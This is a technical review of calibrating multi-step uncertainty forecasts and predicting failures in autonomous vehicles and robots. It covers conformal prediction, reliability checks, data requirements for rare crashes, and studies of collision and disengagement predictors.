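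The number of network passes a diffusion model needs depends on the number of noise-removal steps instead of the number of time steps. Generating 20 clips with 30 steps each takes 600 passes through a network that is usually much larger. Even if the model generated all 20 clips in parallel, each pass would have to finish in 1.7 ms.

Using fewer rollouts saves time but makes the alarm less precise. If the model's crash probability is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 independent rollouts and almost 7 with 20. More rollouts do not make up for a small ensemble, because each network's share of the forecast stays the same.

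A monitor can also run more slowly than the controller. At four forecasts a second, it has 250 ms to compute each one. But if a hazard appears just after one forecast starts, the next won't start for almost 250 ms and can take another 250 ms to finish. At 20 m/s, the car covers about 10 m in that half second, nearly a quarter of its 42 m stopping distance.

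## Measuring and correcting calibration over many steps

If 12 of 100 rollouts end in a crash, a monitor can report a 12% risk, but that figure is a reliable basis for an alarm only if the forecast is calibrated at the horizon where the car still has room to stop. Engineers can measure the calibration error and reduce it by adjusting the forecast's width, but a correction that works for single steps can leave a two-second forecast badly miscalibrated.

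### Checking each horizon

The simplest check is coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall within a given forecast interval. With a calibrated Gaussian forecast, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. For a 20-step rollout, an engineer should measure coverage separately at each step, because forecasts that are too wide early and too narrow late can look calibrated when the steps are pooled.

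A reliability curve checks every probability level at once. For each stated probability p, it shows the share of outcomes that fall below the value the forecast gives for p. If only 70% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% value, the curve passes through (0.9, 0.7) instead of following the diagonal. For crash probabilities, the engineer groups the runs with forecasts near 10% and counts how many crashed. A forecaster that gives every run the average crash rate is calibrated, but it is useless for warning because it never singles out a dangerous run.

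The multi-step root-mean-square z-score compares each error with the standard deviation the model stated for it:

Z = √[ (1/H) Σ ((xₕ − μₕ)/σₕ)² ],

where xₕ is the true value h steps ahead, μₕ and σₕ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and H is the number of steps. A score of 1 is right. A score of 2 means that errors are typically twice as large as the model states, so the model is overconfident. Because the score pools the steps, errors half as large as stated over the first ten steps and 1.32 times as large over the next ten still give exactly 1. One run is also weak evidence. If its error persists, the 20 terms are nearly copies of each other, and a perfectly calibrated model scores above 1.5 in about 13% of runs.

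*Learn Fast, Forget Slow* (McKinnon and Schoellig, 2018) used this score in tests with a 900 kg ground robot. The paper's model, a weighted linear regression, predicts how the robot's speed and turn rate respond to commands. It combines data from earlier runs along the same path with the newest measurements, so it can adapt within a run. The robot repeatedly drove a 65 m path over sand, gravel and concrete. It carried six bags of gravel in some runs, and in some of these loaded runs the software also multiplied its turn commands by 0.7 or 1.2.

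The forecasts covered three seconds in 30 steps. The regression's score stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, while a Gaussian process that kept refitting its settings went above 2.0 in two runs with amplified turn commands. McKinnon and Schoellig give the acceptable range as −0.5 to 1.5, but the score can't be negative, so the lower limit should probably be 0.5.

This is good evidence that a simple model can stay roughly calibrated over three seconds when the robot's load and steering change. But the score covers only the turn rate, and errors in turn rate accumulate into errors in position, which determines whether a vehicle leaves the road. The forecasts also used the commands the robot received, which a live monitor would have to predict. The robot's top speed in the fastest test was only 2.7 m/s.

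Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found much worse calibration in the world model that Li and colleagues released for a four-legged robot. At each step, that model averages the predictions of its five output networks and feeds the result back in. Singh measured coverage after 100 steps, or two seconds, both this way and with each network continuing from its own predictions. A calibrated forecast would have 68% coverage.

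| Model | Continues from | Test trajectories | Coverage within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | The average prediction | 20 | 4.6% |
| Released model | Each network's own predictions | 20 | 33% |
| Singh's rebuilt models, five output networks | Each network's own predictions | 20 | 42% |
| Three fully separate networks | Each network's own predictions | 20 | 48% |
| Five fully separate networks | Each network's own predictions | 4 | 60% |

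Feeding back the networks' average prediction explains much of the shortfall, because their disagreements never accumulate. But the released model covered only 16% of outcomes after one step, before any disagreements could have accumulated. Its output networks share a recurrent network, and 89% of the parameters behind each prediction are identical, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Singh also explains why the model predicts so little noise. The released code trains on the squared error of a random draw from the predicted Gaussian, which averages (μ − y)² + σ². This average is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the true noise, so low predicted noise is not evidence that the environment is predictable.

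The disagreement still tended to be larger where the error was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.83 across trajectories at the first step. An alarm could therefore still use it, with a threshold tuned on recorded runs. These results come from one robot and ten 20-second recordings, and Singh could not determine whether the released model had been trained on those recordings.

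### Recalibrating a dynamics model

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) corrects a model's probabilities without retraining the model. After each trial, the program sets aside some recorded transitions and compares the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. It then fits a curve R that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. If 70% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% value, R maps 0.9 to 0.7, and the true 90% value lies further out in the forecast.

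They added this correction to a version of the program by Chua and colleagues, with a separate curve for each part of the state, and applied it at every step of a rollout. On the simulated half-cheetah, the recalibrated program reached near-optimal performance after about 180,000 steps of experience, half as many as the original needed. It also did at least as well as the original on the two other robot tasks.

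In another test, a program planned a supermarket's orders of perishable goods five days ahead. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped to the store, but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. Together, unmet demand and waste fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%.

For the robot tasks, Malik and colleagues show improved calibration only for one-step predictions. They also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a controller, but that average can be correct even when the range of predicted paths is too narrow. They acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may work just as well if it ranks the possible actions correctly.

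Calibrating single-step forecasts doesn't ensure that a rollout is calibrated, partly because a one-step check can't detect errors that persist across steps. Suppose that half of a car's recordings come from a dry road, where each step adds an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and half from a slippery road, where the standard deviation is 0.15 m. If the model can't tell the roads apart, a forecast that mixes the two error distributions equally is perfectly calibrated at one step. A rollout that draws from this mixture at every step has a standard deviation of 0.5 m after 20 steps. But a real car stays on one road, so the actual standard deviation is 0.22 m if the road is dry and 0.67 m if it is slippery. The rollout's nominal 95% interval misses about 14% of outcomes on the slippery road and almost none on the dry one.

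The inputs also change, because an engineer fits the correction on recorded states, but the model works from its own predictions from the second step onwards. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) shows this effect with medical data. Its correction, fitted on held-out records and then left unchanged, worked best when each prediction started from the patient's recorded state. The calibration error generally grew as the model ran further on its own output.

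The obvious remedy is to correct each horizon separately. In Singh's tests, the released model's spread had to grow by a factor of 6.6 at the first step and 31 at step 100, so no single factor would work for both. With factors fitted on nine recordings, close to 68% of errors on the tenth fell within one standard deviation. At step 100, only 84% fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian. This shortfall matters more for an alarm than the success at one standard deviation, since crashes usually lie in the tails. On recordings that Singh's own models had never seen, coverage at step 100 averaged 67%, but the models were calibrated in only 72 of 180 separate checks.

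### Conformal regions for one horizon

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a Gaussian or any other shape. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a forecast of a car's position two seconds ahead:

1. Train the forecaster on one set of runs and then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to n other runs and record one error per run, the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
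3. Sort the n errors and pick the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 10%, the rank is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 m, every new forecast gets a radius of 0.4 m. A new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds however bad the forecaster is, but a bad forecaster gets a large circle.

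The 90% coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. Steps within a run are not exchangeable, because errors at step 20 tend to exceed those at step 1, but whole runs can be if they come from the same roads and the same controller. The guaranteed 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

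### Covering a whole path

To rule out a collision, the forecast has to cover the car's position at every step. Covering its position after two seconds is little help if the car hits a post after one. If each of twenty steps has 95% coverage and the errors are independent, the joint coverage, or the chance of covering all twenty, is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. If the same runs go wrong at every step, it is close to 95%.

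The union bound works for any dependence between the steps. It divides the allowed miss rate among them, so with 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.25% and needs 99.75% coverage. The required rank, (n + 1) × 0.9975 rounded up, cannot exceed the number of calibration runs, n, so calibration needs at least 399 runs. The table shows how this minimum grows with the number of steps for 95% coverage of the whole path.

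| Steps | Joint coverage at 95% a step, independent errors | Coverage needed per step with the union bound | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 20 | 36% | 99.75% | 399 |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% | 999 |

*Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) points out that the method returns infinitely wide regions when there are too few calibration runs. With exactly 399 runs, the radius at each step is the largest error at that step in the calibration set, so a single run with large errors can set the width of every future forecast.

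Conformal recurrent networks use this bound. According to *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), they treat each step ahead as a separate prediction task and apply the stricter level to each. The argument also allows a network to feed its output back, although *EMForecaster* (2025) says that the network must predict all steps at once. A rollout that starts afresh from each run's recorded history is still a fixed forecaster, so its errors are exchangeable whenever the runs are.

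When errors persist, the union bound sets limits higher than necessary because it counts the same bad runs at every step. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) estimates the dependence between steps. A copula describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. The method uses half of the calibration runs to learn the distribution of errors at each step. It then converts the errors in the other half to ranks between 0 and 1, and searches for the lowest set of limits, one per step, that keeps enough runs within the limits at every step. If the same 5% of runs are the worst at every step, limits near 0.95 are enough, compared with 0.9975 under the union bound.

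Sun and Yu offer a proof that the regions reach the chosen coverage, but the search fits its limits to the same runs used to certify them. Suppose the second half contains 19 runs, the first half is large, and errors at the 20 steps are independent. A 95% target then requires limits that contain all 19 runs, so the search places each limit just above the largest of the 19 errors at that step. A new run has a 95% chance of staying below any one limit, but only a 36% chance of staying below all 20. The problem shrinks when there are many more runs than steps.

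A safer way to use the dependence is to reduce each run to one number. The program divides the error at each step by the typical error for that step, which it learns from separate runs, and records the run's largest ratio. Ordinary split conformal prediction on these ratios gives a single multiplier for the whole path, and 19 calibration runs are enough for a finite 95% region. The region may still be wide because, with so few runs, the largest recorded ratio sets the multiplier.

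Recent methods also adapt the region's width to the situation. *TRACE-CRC* (2026) does this for forecasts of radio channels and counts a path as missed if any step falls outside its region. It reached 93.3% path coverage against a 90% target, with much less excess width than methods that correct every step separately. For cars, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adjusted the predicted position uncertainty of an ensemble and a dropout model on held-out highway data, which brought coverage close to the 95% target.

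### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

A conformal region for a whole path remains valid when errors persist across time steps, because the calibration errors already include that persistence. However, persistent errors reduce the amount of usable data. Singh's ten recordings contain 10,000 time steps but only 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps, and overlapping trajectories would not have added independent evidence.

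Feedback is harder to handle because a forecast changes what the controller does, which changes the runs on which the forecast has to be right. Suppose a model's prediction regions cover 90% of outcomes for half of the possible manoeuvres and 100% for the other half, where they are larger than necessary. Average coverage across all manoeuvres is 95%. But a planner looking for a clear path prefers small regions, so it mostly picks manoeuvres with 90% coverage, and the share of misses rises from 5% towards 10%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise warns that average calibration does not prove that the plans selected for execution are calibrated.

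The choice of test runs can also change which predictions look accurate. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) measured position errors 20 steps ahead, both on a common set of trajectories and on those a model produced while in control. The same model's input conditions ranked differently on the two sets.

Engineers can calibrate on runs in which the final controller uses the forecast. Malik and colleagues come close to this by refitting their correction after every trial. But each new correction changes the controller's choices, so it always relies on data collected under an earlier correction. Any larger change requires a new calibration set, with at least 399 runs for the 20-step union bound. If the car brakes after an alarm and doesn't crash, engineers can't tell whether the alarm was correct. They can repeat the run without braking in a simulator, but simulated roads may differ from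 real ones.

When several distinct futures are possible, a single region around the average can be valid but useless. Suppose a car passes a post 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, each with an error of up to 0.2 m. If the model predicts both paths, a program can measure the distance from the car's actual path to the nearest prediction and draw a region of radius 0.2 m around each prediction, neither of which includes the post. If the model predicts only the left path, the radius must grow to 2.2 m to cover the cars that go right, and the region includes the post.

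The second case is common in video models. *CaliBench* (2026) tested them on physical scenes with known outcome probabilities and found that they concentrate probability on too few outcomes. Often nearly every clip showed the same outcome, although each looked realistic. Drawing more clips from such a model doesn't recover the missing outcomes. Its developers would have to train it to match the outcome frequencies and then check that it does, which can take many clips, as the benchmark needed 1,728 generated videos.

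Changing conditions break exchangeability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared several methods at a target coverage of 90%. Nearly all came close on data with stable statistics, but after the mean shifted, coverage fell to 81% for a weighted method that used a window of past errors.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts to such shifts by changing its own target after each outcome:

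αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where α is the acceptable miss rate, αₜ the rate the program currently uses, γ the step size, and mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next region. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) pursues the same kind of long-run target separately for each horizon. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) adapts its bands during a trajectory and aims to cover all of it, but still assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration set.

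Adaptation is delayed because a program can't score a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed. By then, a car at 20 m/s has travelled 40 m across the ice. The long-run average coverage can also be correct despite many misses on the ice, if the regions are too wide afterwards.

### Good averages with dangerous gaps

Even if conditions don't change, a prediction region with correct average coverage can fail in the cases that matter. If 1% of runs end in a crash, a region that covers every safe run and misses every crash has 99% coverage. It would pass a test for 95% coverage but be useless for warning of crashes.

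He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, measured such gaps in simulations with changing volatility. They divided the range of an input variable into three equal intervals and forecast three steps jointly with a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Overall | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 91.6% | 67.6% | 95.6% | 69.1% |
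| Local calibration | 89.2% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 87.2% |

The union-bound method slightly exceeded its coverage target because most cases fell in the middle, where its regions were wider than necessary. At the extremes, it missed almost a third of the outcomes. The method proposed by He and Yang gives more weight to calibration errors from similar inputs, which removes most of the gap. Its median region size was 31.6, compared with 38.7 for the union bound, but a few enormous regions, where similar cases were scarce, raised the mean to 112.6.

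The same thing happened with real data. In one-hour forecasts of a Texas wind farm's output, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 92.3% of outcomes overall but 79.1% in one of four groups of input conditions.

No method can guarantee useful regions with the right coverage under every individual condition without further assumptions. An engineer can choose groups of conditions in advance, such as wet bends or roads with pedestrians, and calibrate each group separately. With the 20-step union bound, each group needs at least 399 runs of its own. The guarantee doesn't extend to dangerous conditions that the engineer didn't define as a group.

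### Very small failure probabilities

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) calculated how much data a safety guarantee for driving among people would need. The methods they reviewed allowed a failure probability of at least 0.1% per forecast. If each forecast covers ten seconds, that permits a failure about every three hours. They argue for a limit of 10⁻⁸ per forecast, or about one failure in 32 years of continuous driving.

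One study tested several kinds of forecast on recordings of German motorways and made the task unrealistically easy. Each test case had close matches in the training data, the models knew which lane the driver would end up in, and only the first two seconds counted. Gaussian forecasts were reasonable for failure probabilities of 1% or more, but below that they were often wrong by orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better.

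Bounds taken directly from the data avoid the Gaussian assumption, but the amount of data they need grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability. If the measured trend continues, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

Testing one overall failure rate takes far less data. If no failure occurs in n independent forecasts, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ therefore requires 300 million ten-second stretches without a failure, or 60 million km at 20 m/s. But such a test doesn't identify which situations are dangerous, and it would have to start over after a significant change to the software.

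Sampling from a generative model is also slow. Cheng and colleagues assumed 0.05 s per predicted path, based on a model from 2018. At that speed, if the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, generating the 100 million paths needed to expect one failure takes about 58 days. They give the time as more than a month in their appendix but at least a day in their main text. These timings are dated, but even at a millionth of a second per path, the computation would take 100 seconds, too long for a forecast of the next two seconds.

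Cheng and colleagues suggest relying on independent safeguards and on rules about how people behave. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million cases if their failures are independent. They consider independence plausible for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour, since two predictors can misjudge the same driver. One such rule might be that a driver who yields to a merging car will not suddenly accelerate into it. This excludes rare paths without data on them, but offers no protection against a driver who breaks the rule.

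An alarm that sounds at a predicted crash risk of 10% needs accurate probabilities only near 10%, which engineers can check. If 100 independent simulated runs reach the threshold and continue without braking, about 10 should crash, with a standard error of three. This test misses crashes for which the forecast never reached 10%. To find those, engineers have to start from recorded crashes and check what the forecast was while the car could still stop.

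## Forecasting failures in simulated and recorded driving

Recorded crashes are scarce, so most tests of failure forecasts for cars use simulators, recordings of human drivers or logs from self-driving test vehicles. A simulator can produce as many crashes as a researcher wants, give the true position of every car, and rerun a crash with one cause removed, but its roads and cameras are simpler than real ones. Recordings of human drivers contain real roads and weather but hardly any crashes, so researchers have to count a failure whenever a network's command differs too much from the driver's. Test-vehicle logs contain disengagements, the moments when automatic driving ends because a safety system or a person takes over. A disengagement is not necessarily a failure, because the car might have been fine without it.

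### Collisions at a simulated intersection

In *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor (2017) trained a Bayesian convolutional LSTM to predict whether two cars would collide at an intersection. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. The convolutional version stores its memory as a grid, which preserves where things are in the picture. They made the network Bayesian with Monte Carlo dropout, using one mask per sequence.

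Both cars start from rest. The other car accelerates as hard as it can, and the car with the cameras sets off after a delay. If the other car comes from the side, the delay determines whether they collide. An oncoming car hits the camera car whenever the two are in the same lane and otherwise misses it. The network has to predict the outcome from five frames recorded at 20 Hz, which span a fifth of a second. All the clips come from the last five seconds before the collision or, in safe runs, before the closest approach.

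The table shows averages from ten-fold validation, which trains the network ten times and tests it on a different tenth of the clips each time. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| Input | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Right mirror camera | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Dashboard camera | 70.9% | 0.43 |
| Left mirror camera | 74.7% | 0.50 |
| All three cameras | 82.0% | 0.64 |
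| Cameras, position and speed | 77.0% | 0.56 |
| Cameras, position, speed and commands | 82.2% | 0.65 |

Extra cameras clearly helped, but the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. With all inputs, accuracy ranged from 68% to 94% across the ten tests.

These scores probably overstate how well the network would do in a new run. The test clips came from the same simulated runs as the training clips, and neighbouring clips overlapped, so the network may have trained on some of the test frames. Strickland and colleagues report an accuracy above 68% and a correlation above 0.35 for the camera-only network on scenes unlike the training data.

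The scores also don't show how early the network could warn, because they pool clips from all five seconds. A network could score 82% by being correct 82% of the time throughout, or by always being correct in the last 3.2 s and performing at chance before that. The second network's warnings would be more reliable when the driver had to act.

The spread of the network's outputs narrowed as the cars approached each other. In one example with 1,000 dropout passes, the network gave a collision and a miss about equal probability while the cars were far apart, and the passes varied widely. When later images showed that the other car would pass safely, the collision probability fell and the passes agreed more closely. With an oncoming car in the other lane, the outputs first formed two groups, one predicting a collision and the other a miss, then merged into a single peak. Strickland and colleagues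 show this narrowing in a few example runs but don't measure it over the whole test set.

An alarm based on this spread would sound early in both safe and dangerous approaches to the intersection and stop once the network confidently predicted a crash. The average collision probability is therefore the more useful signal there. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, uncertainty rose as the car neared an unfamiliar obstacle. The intersection network also doesn't propagate uncertainty, because it classifies a future event from the current clip without predicting the cars' positions in between.

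### Classifying directly or forecasting first

A program can forecast what the camera will show and then judge whether the forecast looks safe, or it can classify recent images directly. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, compared the two designs on a simulated racing car, which is safe while it stays on the track, and a pole on a cart, which is safe while it leans by no more than six degrees. In both tasks, a neural network chose the commands from images. Their conference version (2024) treats direct classification as the baseline and cites Strickland and colleagues' work as an example.

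The direct classifier receives the last 15 images from the racing car, or the last five of the cart, and predicts whether the system will be safe a set number of steps later. A different horizon requires a newly trained classifier. The main forecast-first pipeline has three stages:

1. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code.
2. An LSTM predicts a future code from the recent ones.
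3. A decoder turns the predicted code into an image, and an evaluator, a separate classifier, judges whether that image is safe.

Both simulators normally run at 50 steps a second, so 200 steps would last four seconds, though a controller may hold each command for several steps.

Mao and colleagues expected the direct classifier to do better at short horizons and the forecast-first pipeline to do better at long ones, but to their surprise the pipeline deteriorated faster as the horizon lengthened. The table compares LSTM versions of both designs on the racing car. The F1 score combines the share of safe cases that a predictor identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. "Missed" is the share of unsafe cases that the predictor called safe, so it gave no warning. The paper calls this the false positive rate.

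| Steps ahead | Direct, F1 | Direct, missed | Forecast first, F1 | Forecast first, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.7 | 3.4% | 92.8 | 11.1% |
| 60 | 87.8 | 17.7% | 74.9 | 29.7% |
| 100 | 80.9 | 30.4% | 52.9 | 22.8% |
| 200 | 72.3 | 37.8% | 35.9 | 18.2% |

At 200 steps, the forecast-first pipeline missed fewer unsafe cases than the direct classifier, but only because it called most cases unsafe. Its F1 score implies that it called roughly three quarters of the safe cases unsafe, compared with about a fifth for the direct classifier. With a different evaluator, the pipeline's F1 score at 200 steps rose to 60.2, but it missed 87.7% of the unsafe cases.

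The direct classifier also led on the cart, with an F1 score of 86.7 at 27 steps against 82.7 for the best forecast-first version. Forecasting whole images without compressing them worked far worse, and on the cart its F1 score fell to zero from six steps onwards. Mao and colleagues attribute the forecast-first design's weakness to the difficulty of learning coherent dynamics over long periods.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with newer networks. They added a Donkey Car, a small physical car that drives by camera on a two-lane track and counts as safe while in the right-hand lane. They also tested Transformers, which can relate each recent time step to every other, and an autoencoder that builds its codes from a fixed, learned list of elements. Each entry below is the highest F1 score that any network of that design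 reached.

| Task | Steps ahead | Best direct classifier | Best forecast-first pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.9 | 89.4 |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Physical car | 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Physical car | 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Physical car | 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

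Forecasting first clearly outperformed direct classification on the racing car but not on the physical car. On the physical car, the best forecast-first pipeline and the best direct classifier had the same F1 scores to two decimal places at 60 and 90 steps, but their rates of missed unsafe cases differed, so the ties may be the result of a copying error. The other forecast-first pipelines scored slightly lower than the best direct classifier at both horizons.

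All the best racing-car results come from one pipeline, which combines a Transformer with the fixed list of code elements. Mao and colleagues credit the attention mechanism, but the forecast-first Transformer without that list scored lower than every direct classifier at all three horizons. The new codes therefore seem to matter more than attention, at least when combined with a Transformer.

The racing-car F1 scores also overstate performance because they treat "safe" as the positive class. A predictor that always answered "safe" would score 67 if half the cases were safe. At 60 steps, the best pipeline scored 94.6 while missing 18% of the unsafe cases, which is possible only if at least about 61% of the test cases were safe. Always answering "safe" would then score at least 76. At 180 steps, the forecast-first pipelines missed 34% to 36% of the unsafe cases, and the direct classifiers missed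 43% to 54%. This favours forecasting first, but the designs may have had different false-alarm rates.

### Calibration of the safety forecasts

Both papers also convert the networks' outputs into probabilities and use separate data to correct them. They then measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts with similar stated probabilities.

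For the racing car at 200 steps, the correction in the 2023 study reduced the direct classifier's calibration error from 0.25 to 0.018 and the forecast-first pipeline's from 0.010 to 0.001. The pipeline's corrected error doesn't fit its Brier score of 0.43, because well-calibrated probabilities can't score much above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The conformal bound on the pipeline's calibration error was also very wide, at 0.41 compared with 0.017 for the direct classifier. Both the Brier score and the bound suggest that the pipeline's probabilities were unusable at this horizon and that its tiny calibration error is misleading.

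The 2025 paper reports racing-car calibration errors for three networks that are identical to those in the 2023 paper, although the networks' F1 and Brier scores had changed. The results from the physical car are therefore better evidence, and they favor the forecast-first design. At 90 steps, the corrected calibration error averaged 0.09 over the four forecast-first pipelines and 0.15 over the four direct classifiers. The pipeline with the best F1 score was the worst calibrated of the four forecast-first pipelines, with an error of 0.15. The simplest of them, which used an LSTM, had an error of 0.03.

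### How forecast images drift from real ones

Forecast images become blurred and distorted, and some of the racing-car forecasts had inverted colours, with the track lighter than the grass instead of darker. An evaluator trained on real images can misjudge a forecast like this even if it shows the car in the right place. In 2023, Mao and colleagues wrote an evaluator for the racing car that uses the average brightness around the car to judge whether it is on the track, and the median brightness of the whole image to detect inverted colours. They trained another evaluator on images they had blurred, inverted, brightened or darkened.

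In 2025 they used a more general remedy. The program makes several altered copies of each forecast image, for instance by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's predictions on them. It then adjusts the evaluator slightly to make the average prediction more confident, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The table shows the share of unsafe images that the evaluator classified as safe. The distorted forecasts are 500 images per task that people labelled by hand.

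| Task | Ordinary images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Physical car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

On the racing car, distortion caused a nearly perfect evaluator to miss more than half of the unsafe cases. A poor result from a forecast-first pipeline may therefore mean that the evaluator misclassified the forecast, not that the forecast was wrong.

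The adjustment helped least on the cart, possibly because rotating the image changes the angle of the pole, which determines safety. The method also raises the evaluator's confidence whether or not the verdict is right. This is a disadvantage for alarms because it can hide the uncertainty that an unfamiliar image should cause.

### Why this doesn't test propagated uncertainty

Mao and colleagues come close to testing whether forecasting gives earlier warnings, because they compare a forecast with a direct prediction on the same images at the same horizon. But neither design propagates uncertainty. The forecaster trains on squared error and produces a single future, which may be an average of several possible ones. The evaluator then computes a probability from that one forecast, so the probability doesn't include the uncertainty about which future will happen.

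The direct classifier trains on labelled failures and also predicts a future outcome, so the comparison is between two ways of predicting failure. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' alarm used a one-step estimate of the steering network's uncertainty about its current command.

The experiments also don't measure lead time. Each predictor predicts only whether the system will be safe at one particular step, so a car that leaves the track at step 50 and returns by step 100 counts as safe at a horizon of 100. Measuring lead time would require running the predictor throughout each drive and recording when it first raised an alarm.

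Experimenters could run a direct test on the same simulated racing car. An ensemble of forecasters, each drawing random futures, could supply the propagated uncertainty, and an ensemble of controllers could supply the one-step estimate. They would then set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate per safe run and compare their lead times.

### Predicting a driving network's errors on real roads

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used about 150,000 sequences recorded by a camera car in Switzerland. They trained a recurrent network to predict the human driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from the last few images, taken four times a second. They then trained a second network, with nearly the same structure, to predict when the first would make an error.

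They split the recordings into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part, trained the failure predictor on the network's errors in the second, and used the third for testing. The separation matters because a network makes unusually small errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on those errors would predict too few failures.

A failure is a difference from the human driver of at least 5° or 2 km/h under the strictest definition, and 10° or 5 km/h under the loosest. The predictor outputs "hazardous" if it expects a failure now or within the next two seconds. A warning two seconds ahead would come slightly too late for a car at 20 m/s, which needs 2.1 s to brake, not counting a human's reaction time. The test also doesn't distinguish a failure two seconds away from one that is already happening.

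Hecker and colleagues assumed that a human takes over whenever the predicted risk is highest, up to a fixed share of driving time. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals or when Monte Carlo dropout showed the greatest uncertainty. The failure predictor removed more failures than either alternative. With the human driving a quarter of the time, the reported safety gain over regular handovers was 19% under the strictest definition of failure and 154% under the loosest. If these gains compare the failures that remain, regular handovers would leave 75% of failures, and the predictor would leave 63% under the strictest definition and 30% under the loosest.

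Because each method gets the same share of manual driving, this study comes nearest to a matched comparison between a prediction of future failure and a one-step uncertainty estimate. But the failure predictor was trained on thousands of labelled errors, which dropout doesn't use. To isolate the benefit of looking ahead, Hecker and colleagues would have needed a third network trained on the same errors to recognise only present failures. Their predictor also predicts failure directly from images, without a rollout. None of the driving studies, from Strickland and colleagues (2017) to Mao and colleagues (2025), compares propagated uncertainty with one-step uncertainty at equal false-alarm rates.

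Disagreement with the human driver is also a weak proxy for failure. The driving network wasn't given the driver's destination, so at a junction it might predict going straight on when the driver turned right. Hecker and colleagues found many failures at intersections and attribute them partly to this. A failure predictor can score well on such cases by recognising junctions, even if both choices are safe. And because the network never controlled the car, its errors couldn't build up. In real driving, a small steering error changes the next image and can lead to a larger error.

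### Learning from interventions in test vehicles

Test vehicles drive themselves, so their logs include the consequences of their own commands. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a predictor on sensor data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The predictor treats the driving system as a black box, so it needs no access to the system's internal uncertainty.

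*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) combined data on the car's state with camera images. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the method averages the failure probabilities from separate models, one of which detects fast changes such as sudden braking. The magazine reports that, in a test with 14 hours of driving on public roads and about 2,500 driver interventions, the method was more than 85% accurate up to seven seconds before an intervention, with a false-positive rate of 20%.

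Taken literally, those figures mean an intervention every 20 s, which is implausibly often for a car on public roads. The 14 hours may instead consist of selected clips, such as the ten seconds before each intervention and an equal amount of successful driving. If half the clips ended in an intervention, 85% accuracy with false alarms in 20% of the safe clips would mean the method caught 90% of the interventions.

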